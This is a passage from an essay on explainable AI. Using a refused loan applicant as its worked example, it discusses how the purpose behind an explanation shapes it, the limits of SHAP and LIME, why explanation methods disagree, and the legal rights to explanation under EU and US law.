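The average applicant earns £35,000 and owes £3,000, and half of the applicants are women, so the average score is 26.5. Compared with that average, the applicant's Shapley values are −5 for income, −2.5 for sex and −2 for debt. These numbers are correct, but they are a poor answer for each of four people who might ask about the refusal. Each person's purpose largely settles what to explain, how finely to divide the factors and what to do about joint effects:

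| Purpose | What to explain | Level of detail | Joint effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant wants the loan | The refusal, compared with acceptance | Things she can change, such as her total debt | Changes that only work in combination |
| The developer wants to find a bug | The score, compared with the score on correct data | Each entry in the raw data | Entries that duplicate or mask one another |
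| The auditor wants to detect discrimination | Decisions about women, compared with those about similar men | Sex, separate from everything else | Sex together with features that stand in for it |
| The scientist wants to learn about borrowers | Repayment, compared with default | Factors that could be causes | Features that move together in the population |

The applicant can get the loan by earning £3,000 more or by paying off £1,500. Debt comes last in the list of Shapley values, but many people would find it easier to change. She can also combine smaller changes. If she earns £1,000 more she scores 18, and if she pays off £1,000 she scores 19. Neither is enough, but doing both brings her to 20.

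Suppose the £4,000 is a single £2,000 balance that somebody entered twice. With the right figure, she would have scored 21 and got the loan. A developer who sees only one number for debt has no reason to suspect this, but two identical entries are easy to notice. In this formula, each entry lowers her score by 4 points. If a model instead applied one penalty for having any large balance, deleting one copy would change nothing, and the developer would have to delete both to see their effect.

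An auditor would compare the applicant with a man who has the same income and debt. He scores 22 and gets the loan, so changing her sex alone would have reversed the decision. The share of −2.5 is only half of the five-point penalty, because half of the comparison group also gets it. If the bank replaced $w$ with something closely related to sex, such as years of part-time work, changing her sex on the form would have no effect. The auditor would then have to change her sex and her years of part-time work together, or compare the acceptance rates of men and women.

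The scientist wants to know why some borrowers fail to repay, and the bank's formula may be wrong about that. For example, women may repay as reliably as men even though the formula penalizes them. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* between "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". To answer the second question, the scientist needs repayment records and has to ask whether debt leads to default or something else, such as losing a job, causes both.

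### Pragmatic and pluralist theories

Van Fraassen's theory of explanation leads to the same conclusion. Philosophers call it pragmatic because its contrast class and relevance relation depend on who is asking and why, not only on the facts. For the applicant, the contrast is a successful application, and only things she can change are relevant. For the auditor, the contrast is a similar man, and it doesn't matter what the applicant can change.

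Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, apply this idea to medical AI. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences for the purpose under discussion. Their example is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. The doctors cared little about what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless, but they wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support.

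On this view, the purpose that counts can differ from the one the audience has in mind. A bank might argue that applicants only need to know how to do better next time, and a campaigner might reply that they should also be able to contest a refusal. Nyrup and Robinson's definition does not settle who is right, but it makes clear that they disagree about what applicants should be able to do rather than about a method.

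*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) proposes four kinds of explanation instead of a single definition. A *diagnostic* explanation identifies what inside the model led to a particular output, and an *expectation* explanation describes how the model behaves in general. An *explication* makes an output understandable to a person, and a *role* explanation justifies using the model in its social setting. Yao judges each kind by what it helps somebody change, so an explanation that is perfect as a diagnosis may still be bad as an explication.

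LIME and Shapley values give diagnostic explanations. Yao compares such methods to a flight recorder. Investigators of an air crash start with its data, but the cause may lie in maintenance or operating procedures, which the recorder doesn't cover. Our developer needs a diagnostic explanation, while an auditor asking whether the bank should use this model at all needs a role explanation. None of the four kinds fits the scientist's question well, because she is asking about borrowers and they all explain the model or its use.

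### Does this let any explanation pass?

If an explanation only has to suit a purpose, any account seems to qualify, because someone can always invent a purpose that it suits. Nyrup and Robinson consider a version of Kitcher and Salmon's astrology example in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives ask why. Suppose the relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, whether or not it is true. Nyrup and Robinson accept that the positions of the stars would then be a good explanation.

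Nyrup and Robinson compare "good explanation" with "tall". Someone 180 centimetres in height is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but once we know which group we mean, whether they are tall is a matter of fact. In the same way, whether an explanation is good depends on its purpose. Astrology could then count as a good explanation if the purpose were only to give a coherent story. They think this matters less than it seems to, because people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and astrology isn't. Anyone who wants to give relatives only a coherent story has made an ethical choice, which others can criticise as paternalistic.

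I think this reply works for the loan, because all four purposes require true statements. The purpose determines what to test, but the result depends on the model. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with £1,500 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this by lowering her debt to £2,500 and running the model again. The new score is 20, so the statement is true. If the bank had said £1,000, the score would be 19 and the statement would be false, even if she found it satisfying.

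Somebody has to set the purpose in advance, as with the question. Otherwise, a bank whose explanation doesn't help applicants can always say the explanation had a different purpose.

A good explanation also needs more than faithfulness. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, point out that an engineer debugging a model may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson may give up some of it for an explanation short enough to use. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a rejected applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features, although an extra $200 of income would have been enough to get the loan. Every number in that list could be correct without showing the applicant how small a change was needed.

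### What the numbers leave open

Popular methods can do badly when tested against a specific purpose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the shares SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign to features can be no better than guessing for two common tasks. These are *recourse*, which means finding out whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the score, and detecting *spurious features*, which means finding out whether the score reacts to something that shouldn't matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

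The proof covers every method that is both complete and linear. *Complete* means that the features' shares add up exactly to the difference between the explained score and the reference score. *Linear* here means that when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

One feature is enough to see the problem. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0, so that completeness fixes the share at $f(1) - f(0)$. The following models change direction, if at all, at 0.5:

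| Model | Score up to 0.5 | Score above 0.5 | Share at 1 | Score if the feature rises from 1 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | $x$ | $x$ | 1 | 1.2 |
| Rises, then falls | $3x$ | $2 - x$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rises, then stays level | $2x$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Falls, then rises | $3 - 5x$ | $x$ | −2 | 1.2 |

The first three models all give the feature a share of 1, although raising the feature increases the score in the first, lowers it in the second and doesn't change it in the third. The fourth model behaves exactly like the first near the input, but its share is −2. The share depends on the score at the reference, which doesn't show how the score changes near the input.

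Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any number of features. For any behaviour near the input and any share, a flexible enough family of models contains one that has both, because a model's behaviour elsewhere can be adjusted to produce the share without changing its behaviour near the input.

To see what "no better than guessing" means, imagine that an applicant has a rule for turning shares into advice, either "raise it" or "lower it". The first two models in the table have the same share, so the rule must treat them alike. If it says "raise it" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1 - p$ for the second. These add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the shares and tossed a coin. In the language of statistics, sensitivity (how often a test detects an effect that is there) and specificity (how often it correctly reports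 that there is none) obey

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

when each refers to the worst case among the models.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model, but on real models shares might give the wrong advice less than half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with the references they chose, the sign of the share disagreed with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time, but less than half.

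They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all tests. On the tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both end-tasks concern what happens near the input. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing. I give the image result less weight because each feature was a single pixel, and people rarely ask what would happen if one pixel changed.

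### When the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously, that at least some of the references lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the family of models is flexible enough to bend away from the input. Neural networks usually meet these conditions, but linear models don't. If our applicant knew that the bank's formula was linear, she could divide each share by her distance from the average and recover the whole formula. For debt, this gives $-2 / (4 - 3) = -2$. The shares are therefore much more useful to somebody who knows what kind of model produced them.

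Plain gradients are reliable for very small changes, since the gradient measures exactly what such changes do. The theorem does not show that SHAP fails at its intended task, which is dividing up the difference from a reference. Problems arise when someone uses its shares to decide what to change.

Integrated Gradients can fall outside the theorem in practice, because it was not complete on the mixture-of-experts model that Nguyen studied. Smaller pilot tests on two other models of this type showed similar problems. But when the theorem's proof of failure does not apply to a method, that is not evidence that the method works.

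Nguyen found that the rankings were often useful for identifying influential tokens. They beat random rankings for 78% of targets when the test restored tokens in order of importance, and in most of the tests that removed tokens. The size of the error in the total correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 for removal and −0.22 for restoration), so completeness was a poor guide to whether a ranking was useful for this task. A ranking that finds influential tokens may still not show which way to change them.

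Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to run the model. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, draw $n$ random values for it from the neighbourhood, run the model on each, and report an effect if any of them moves the score far enough. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real effect is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the score that we care about, $\delta$ is the width of the neighbourhood and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. The slope matters because a steep enough model could hide a large effect in a stretch so narrow that every query misses it.

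If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $L$ is 1, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially when several features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. That many runs would be quick on a small loan model but would take a lot of computation on a large language model. The guarantee also needs a value for $L$, which is often unknown for a deep network.

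### Confirming a suspicion and finding a fault

An explanation can work for one purpose and fail for a closely related one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image networks to rely on a signal unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the label associated with that signal more than 85% of the time. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the fault.

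When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, four attribution methods highlighted it fairly well. For hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to one that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the methods also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who sees a highlighted tag can't be sure that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

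Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for a faulty classifier:

| Explanation | Not warned about possible signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
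| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, such as stripes, so it is useful for confirming a suspicion but can't test for a concept that nobody has thought of. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. The heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it.

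These experiments are several years old and cover only images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 reply, argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals after all, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

### What helps people decide?

More recent studies test whether explanations help people with particular decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares the value of explanations in three kinds of task: detecting deception, judging the sentiment of reviews and auditing a model's alignment. Explanations could improve on people's unaided performance much more in some tasks than in others. The study therefore suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

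In the deception task, some participants saw LIME heatmaps, others saw similar examples, and others saw heatmaps that highlighted random words. All three improved people's decisions. Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, so the improvement with LIME doesn't prove that people learned anything from its weights. They may have just read the text more carefully. A study that compared LIME only with no explanation would miss this possibility.

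Counterfactuals seem better suited to applicants, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with a single value ("an income of £33,000") and counterfactuals with a range of values. Participants saw the explanations as sentences, tables or pictures, so that presentation style wouldn't decide the result. They first studied some cases, then saw new ones without the model's prediction or an explanation, and a final block measured their trust. The study did not confirm the benefits earlier work found for single-value counterfactuals.

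The smallest change in the data may not be the easiest for the applicant. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, after a pilot with 20 others. The results supported methods that let the difficulty of each change vary from person to person. In our example, paying off £1,500 is the smaller change in pounds, but an applicant with no savings and the offer of extra shifts might prefer to earn £3,000 more. Both are correct counterfactuals, and the model has no information about which is easier for her.

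Asking people what they think of an explanation is a different kind of test. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 participants rated counterfactuals on qualities such as how understandable, plausible and satisfying they were. Such ratings are useful to a company that wants satisfied customers, but they can't show whether an applicant who follows the advice will get the loan. None of these studies examines a single refusal for all four purposes above.

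### When the bank and the applicant want different things

In the cases discussed so far, the person providing the explanation has wanted it to work. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such a setting cooperative in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. For example, a developer debugging her own model has no reason to mislead herself. In an adversarial setting, the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that refuses a loan, for instance, may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use to contest the decision.

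The bank can do this without lying. Our applicant would have got the loan if she had earned £3,000 more, and she would also have got it if she had been a man. Both statements are true, but the bank can send her only the first. Martens and colleagues give a similar example of cherry-picking, in which a bank hides the counterfactual about gender. They also list increasing people's acceptance of an AI system as one of five purposes of explanations, and a selective explanation may serve that purpose very well.

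Bordt and colleagues show how much choice a bank has. In a public dataset with 20 features on German borrowers, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The bank can also choose the model. For the typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression, even though both models had made the same decision about that borrower. If the bank uses SHAP, it can choose the reference as well. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

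Testing for faithfulness doesn't solve this problem, because each of these explanations can be true of the bank's model. The reply to the astrology objection relied on a purpose that was already set, but here the bank can choose whichever purpose suits it.

Bordt and colleagues advise an outside examiner to ignore the bank's explanations. Just to check that the explanations match the bank's decisions, she needs to run the model on inputs she chooses, and if she can do that, she can test the decisions directly. In our example, one extra run with $w = 0$ reveals the discrimination. Some of her tests may resemble an explanation method, but she chooses the comparison and the reference herself. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can establish from queries alone.

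This advice seems right for an auditor, as long as the bank gives her access to the model it uses. It helps the applicant much less, because she usually sees only what the bank sends her. If the bank tells her to earn £3,000 more, she can act on that, but she won't find out that a man with her income and debt would have got the loan.

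## Does agreement between methods show that an explanation is right?

An applicant who doesn't trust the bank's explanation of why it refused her might ask for a second one, made with a different method. LIME and SHAP might both rank her debt as the most important factor, but how much this confirms the explanation depends on why they agree. The two methods often disagree.

### The disagreement problem

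Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen explanations disagree.

Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They looked at which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. To see how they work, suppose two methods explain the same refusal as follows, with negative numbers counting against the applicant:

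| | Income | Debt | Age | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | −5 | −4 | +2 | −1 |
| Method B | −4 | −2 | −3 | +1 |

The first four measures look only at the top features by size, here the top three:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features on both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same place on both | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Top features with the same sign on both | 2/3 |
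| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same place and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5/6 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.8 |

So a claim that two methods "agree" means little until we know the measure.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They drew enough samples that drawing more hardly changed the explanations, so sampling noise is unlikely to account for much of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for a number of defendants, meaning that one method partly reversed the other's ranking of the features. Disagreement was stronger on German credit data, with 20 features,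 and stronger again on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which worked with the same patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had one of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this difference in granularity may be responsible. That is possible, but the two comparisons also involve different methods.

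The number of features affects the scores too. For the data about defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random ones share 3.6 on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 on this data is no better than chance.

A second group of 25 people, about half of them from industry, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent the paper was, another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition, and nearly a quarter amounted to "LIME and SHAP are for tables". None of these reasons involves checking the model. Fourteen of the participants had met such conflicts at work. Seven of them had a personal rule for choosing, five had no way to choose, and two proposed measuring how well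 each explanation fits the model. (The paper's figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do therefore stands for 12 people.)

Measuring the fit is the most sensible of these answers, but it may not identify a single best explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation, because they rest on different assumptions about what the explanation claims and which comparisons are relevant to that claim.

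More recent measurements are similar. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. Their rankings of the eight shared features agreed so weakly that the agreement could be due to chance. SHAP explanations of different models agreed more closely than SHAP and LIME did with each other.

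Disagreement between methods can also change which model someone picks. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to classify chest X-rays. They measured how much each network's heatmaps overlapped before and after a second stage of training, using only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly at both stages.

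| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

A hospital that wanted the network with the most stable explanations would choose InceptionV3 under one method and DenseNet201 under the other. ResNet50V2 came last under both, so the ranking didn't depend entirely on the method. But a vendor could report the results from whichever method favored its product.

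### Why the methods disagree

Tessa Han and two colleagues proposed in 2022 that the six methods in Krishna's comparison all approximate the model with a simpler function around the input, as Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues summarise it in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). The methods differ in which neighbourhood around the input they cover and how they measure the fit. According to Elangovan and Ting, Han and colleagues also showed that no single method can approximate every model faithfully.

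Explanation methods can disagree even on a linear model. For example, a bank might score applicants by adding income to twice savings, both in thousands of pounds, and refuse anyone who scores below 35. An applicant with an income of 32 and savings of 1 scores 34 and is refused. The plain gradient is $(1, 2)$, which ranks savings first, and SmoothGrad gives the same result because the slope is constant. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with zero as the reference both give $(32, 2)$, which ranks income first. The first two methods measure how much another £1,000 of income or savings would change the score, while the other two measure how much each contributed to the 34 points.

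Krishna and colleagues found this pattern on their tabular data. Gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and multiplied gradients agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair consistently disagreed with those in the other.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to two further causes, how methods treat absent features and how they treat interactions, and shows that the first alone can make methods disagree. In its example, a feature $x_4$ enters the model only as $2x_4$. Independent replacement recovers that straight line, but the conditional method adds a curve because $x_4$ is correlated with another feature that the model uses.

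Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since each follows from its own assumptions. That seems right for the gradient and the shares above. But if two programs are meant to estimate the same Shapley values from the same reference and they return different numbers, at least one of the results is wrong.

### When agreement counts as evidence

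Scientists have long treated agreement between different methods as a good sign. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "truth is the intersection of independent lies": if several models make different false assumptions and reach the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this idea to AI. An explanation has *explanatory robustness* if different methods with the same goal give

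1. the same explanation for the same model or prediction, and
2. different explanations for different models or predictions.

For a prediction $z$ and two methods $X$ and $\hat X$, the first condition is

$$d\bigl(X(z),\, \phi(\hat X(z))\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

where $\phi$ converts one method's output into a form comparable with the other's, $d$ measures the difference, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference we are willing to tolerate. Somebody has to choose all three.

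Agreement or disagreement between methods is evidence about whether an explanation is right only if the methods share a goal. Schuster and Boge give the example of comparing a SHAP summary of a whole model with a LIME explanation of one decision, which have different goals. The gradient and the shares in the bank's linear model also have different goals, although both explain a single score.

The second condition catches methods that agree regardless of what they are used to explain. Schuster and Boge cite an experiment in which several kinds of heatmap looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for networks with random weights. Some of these methods largely trace the edges in a picture, so two of them will produce similar heatmaps for a photograph of a dog even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe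 a related example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a method gave almost the same explanation for the labels "husky" and "flute" on the same photograph of a dog.

Since all the methods can agree and still be wrong, Schuster and Boge require each method to pass a test alone before anyone compares it with others. To pass, a method should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. This is a reasonable filter, but "similar" has to be defined carefully. Applied strictly, the test would reject the gradient on $\max(a, b)$ because it accurately follows an abrupt change in the model.

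Levins's word "independent" matters a great deal, as a simple example shows. Suppose one of ten features matters most, and each of two methods identifies it 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, both methods are right in 49% of cases and make the same mistake in 1%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose a shared assumption leads both to the same wrong feature in 20% of cases, and in the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, with errors independent and evenly spread as before. Each method is still right 70% of the time overall, but when they agree, they are right only about 75% of the time.

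*XALIGN* (2026) argues that agreement between methods is a practical sign that an explanation is robust. It compares TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME on the German credit data and finds coherent patterns for loan length, loan amount and checking account status. LIME's agreement with the other two is some evidence of robustness. But TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both calculate Shapley values, one from the structure of the trees and the other by sampling, so their agreement with each other is mostly evidence that the calculation worked. *XALIGN* argues more convincingly that disagreement deserves attention, because it may point to interactions, sharp bends in the model or regions with little data.

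Very different methods can agree because they share a default. Sarpong and Commey list an input of all zeros among the common references, and note that many gradient-based programs use it. In the bank's formula, an applicant with an income of 32 and no savings scores 32. With zero as the reference, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give $(32, 0)$. LIME gives the same result if "off" means zero, because switching her savings off changes nothing. Gradients multiplied by the input also give $(32, 0)$, because the slope for savings is multiplied by zero.

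All four methods agree that savings contributed nothing. But if the average applicant earns 30 and has savings of 5, our applicant is 2 points ahead on income and 10 points behind on savings, so her lack of savings is the whole reason she scored below average. Of the six methods that Krishna and colleagues compared, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad would give a different result. Both give $(1, 2)$, which shows that savings matter, but a majority vote would reject that result.

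Agreement can still be informative. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared equally accurate models of the same data and found that when their explanations agreed more, they also tended to match the process that generated the data more closely. That is encouraging for a scientist who studies borrowers, but it doesn't test whether two methods that agree about one model are right about it. Schuster and Boge likewise leave it to future experiments to measure how strongly their criteria correlate with correct explanations.

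### Training a model so that its explainers agree

If disagreement is a nuisance, one can also train it away. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small neural networks to make

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D$$

as small as possible. Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ measures the network's errors on its task, $D$ measures the disagreement between its gradients and its Integrated Gradients, and $\lambda$ sets how much the disagreement counts.

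On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. On data about electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points as agreement rose, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

The methods might have reached agreement by becoming equally uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help with the task. LIME put at least one of them in its top five for 11.8% of the electricity cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. With SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. So the methods didn't reach agreement by getting worse at excluding random features, but a method can exclude those and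 still rank the useful ones wrongly.

Consensus training also made the networks more linear. This is expected, because if the slope at the input equals the average slope along the path, the network's output probably changes almost linearly along that path. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. One possible reason is that slopes and shares can rank features differently even in a perfectly linear model, as in the bank's formula.

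A bank could reasonably use this technique if it wants a model whose explanations depend less on the choice of method. It would have to make its decisions with the retrained model, because the new explanations don't describe the old one. After the bank trains a model to make two methods agree, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, just as two clocks set to match don't confirm the time. The training also wouldn't help the applicant with no savings, because the bank's model is already linear and the methods that misled her already agreed.

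### Should anyone use post-hoc explanations at all?

Some critics see a more basic problem than disagreement between methods. They think LIME can only rationalise a decision, because its linear model doesn't compute what the network computes and sometimes predicts a different output.

The best defence of LIME's simplifications comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas with a law that treats its molecules as if they never attracted one another. That is false, but it makes the law simple enough to use, and users learn from it that the attraction hardly matters under ordinary conditions. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces without sex. If such idealised models give real understanding, simplifying is no objection to LIME. Like them, LIME leaves out what makes little difference, and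 it concentrates on small changes, which an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

This counters the claim that post-hoc explanations must fail in principle. But physicists know fairly well when the gas law breaks down, and LIME's users rarely know when its explanations do. The gas law sets negligible effects to zero, whereas LIME may give a factor zero weight only because the user asked for a short list, or because it assigned the effect of one savings account to another. The analogy therefore supports an explanation only after someone has tested how well it predicts the model's outputs, as a scientist would.

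Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read directly. Her strongest point is that such a model is its own explanation. For example, anyone who can see the bank's formula can work out the effect of savings from any reference, without needing different methods to agree. Rudin also contends that, for many tables of data, such models are about as accurate as opaque ones.

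The usual reply to Rudin's advice is that nobody knows how to follow it for the most capable systems. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, recommends readable models where they are feasible but accepts that large language models have no known readable design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing links the model's internal variables to an explanation, and that training has to create this link. Rudin's advice seems hard to improve on for a loan model with a few dozen features, but it is less helpful to someone who has to investigate a language model already in use.

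Afroogh and more than forty co-authors propose having experts verify the results of opaque models instead of trying to explain the models to users. They compare AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed for decades on the basis of clinical tests without fully understanding how it works. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI system that came with explanations. The explanations didn't help them notice the bias, though this figure alone doesn't show that the explanations caused the drop in accuracy.

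Afroogh and colleagues also argue that if a simpler model explains an opaque one completely and faithfully, the opaque one is no longer opaque and the simpler one is unnecessary. If it doesn't, a third model is needed to explain the gap between them, then a fourth, and so on. This regress isn't convincing, because the gap only needs to be measured, which someone can do by counting how often the simpler model correctly predicts the opaque one's output.

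Verification seems the better basis for deciding whether to deploy a system. But a list of suspicious words revealed a fault in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier that an accuracy test had missed. A refused applicant also can't learn what counted against her from a certificate that the bank's model is accurate on average. Afroogh and colleagues accept that the tools help developers debug models, and their criticism is of explanations meant to win users' trust.

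Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep post-hoc explanation but have researchers define what an explanation should achieve before they invent another way to produce one. They had a language model classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers matched their own in 88% of a sample of 25. Of the 617 papers, 77% presented new methods, 11% formally defined the goal and 11% included user studies. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who most often chose a method because it was easy to implement. Of those surveyed, 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, although three-quarters had found explanations at least moderately helpful.

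One objection is that deep learning itself advanced by trial and error, and the theory came later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that rising accuracy clearly showed progress in deep learning, but explanation research has no such signal. The disagreement problem supports this, since two methods can give conflicting lists without any sign of which method is better.

Definitions won't end all the disagreement, because independent and conditional replacement are both precisely defined and still give different shares. But a definition can make a claim testable. Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as a good example, because "the smallest change that would have got her the loan" is either right or wrong once someone has said how to measure the size of a change. A claim about "the importance of her savings" can't be judged right or wrong until someone says what she is being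 compared with.

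## What should be checked before an explanation is relied on?

The law in the European Union and the United States entitles many people who are refused credit to an explanation. But it dictates only some of the choices that shape the explanation, so a lender can comply and still decide much of what the applicant is told.

### What the law settles

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk AI system and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

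Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it isn't among the exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, a 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much Article 86 can help an applicant before then.

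An older right comes from the EU's data protection law. The EU Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that an account of how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

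In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. The official commentary describes ways to select them, including comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and comparing her with all applicants.

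| Rule | Question | Level of detail | Joint effects | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
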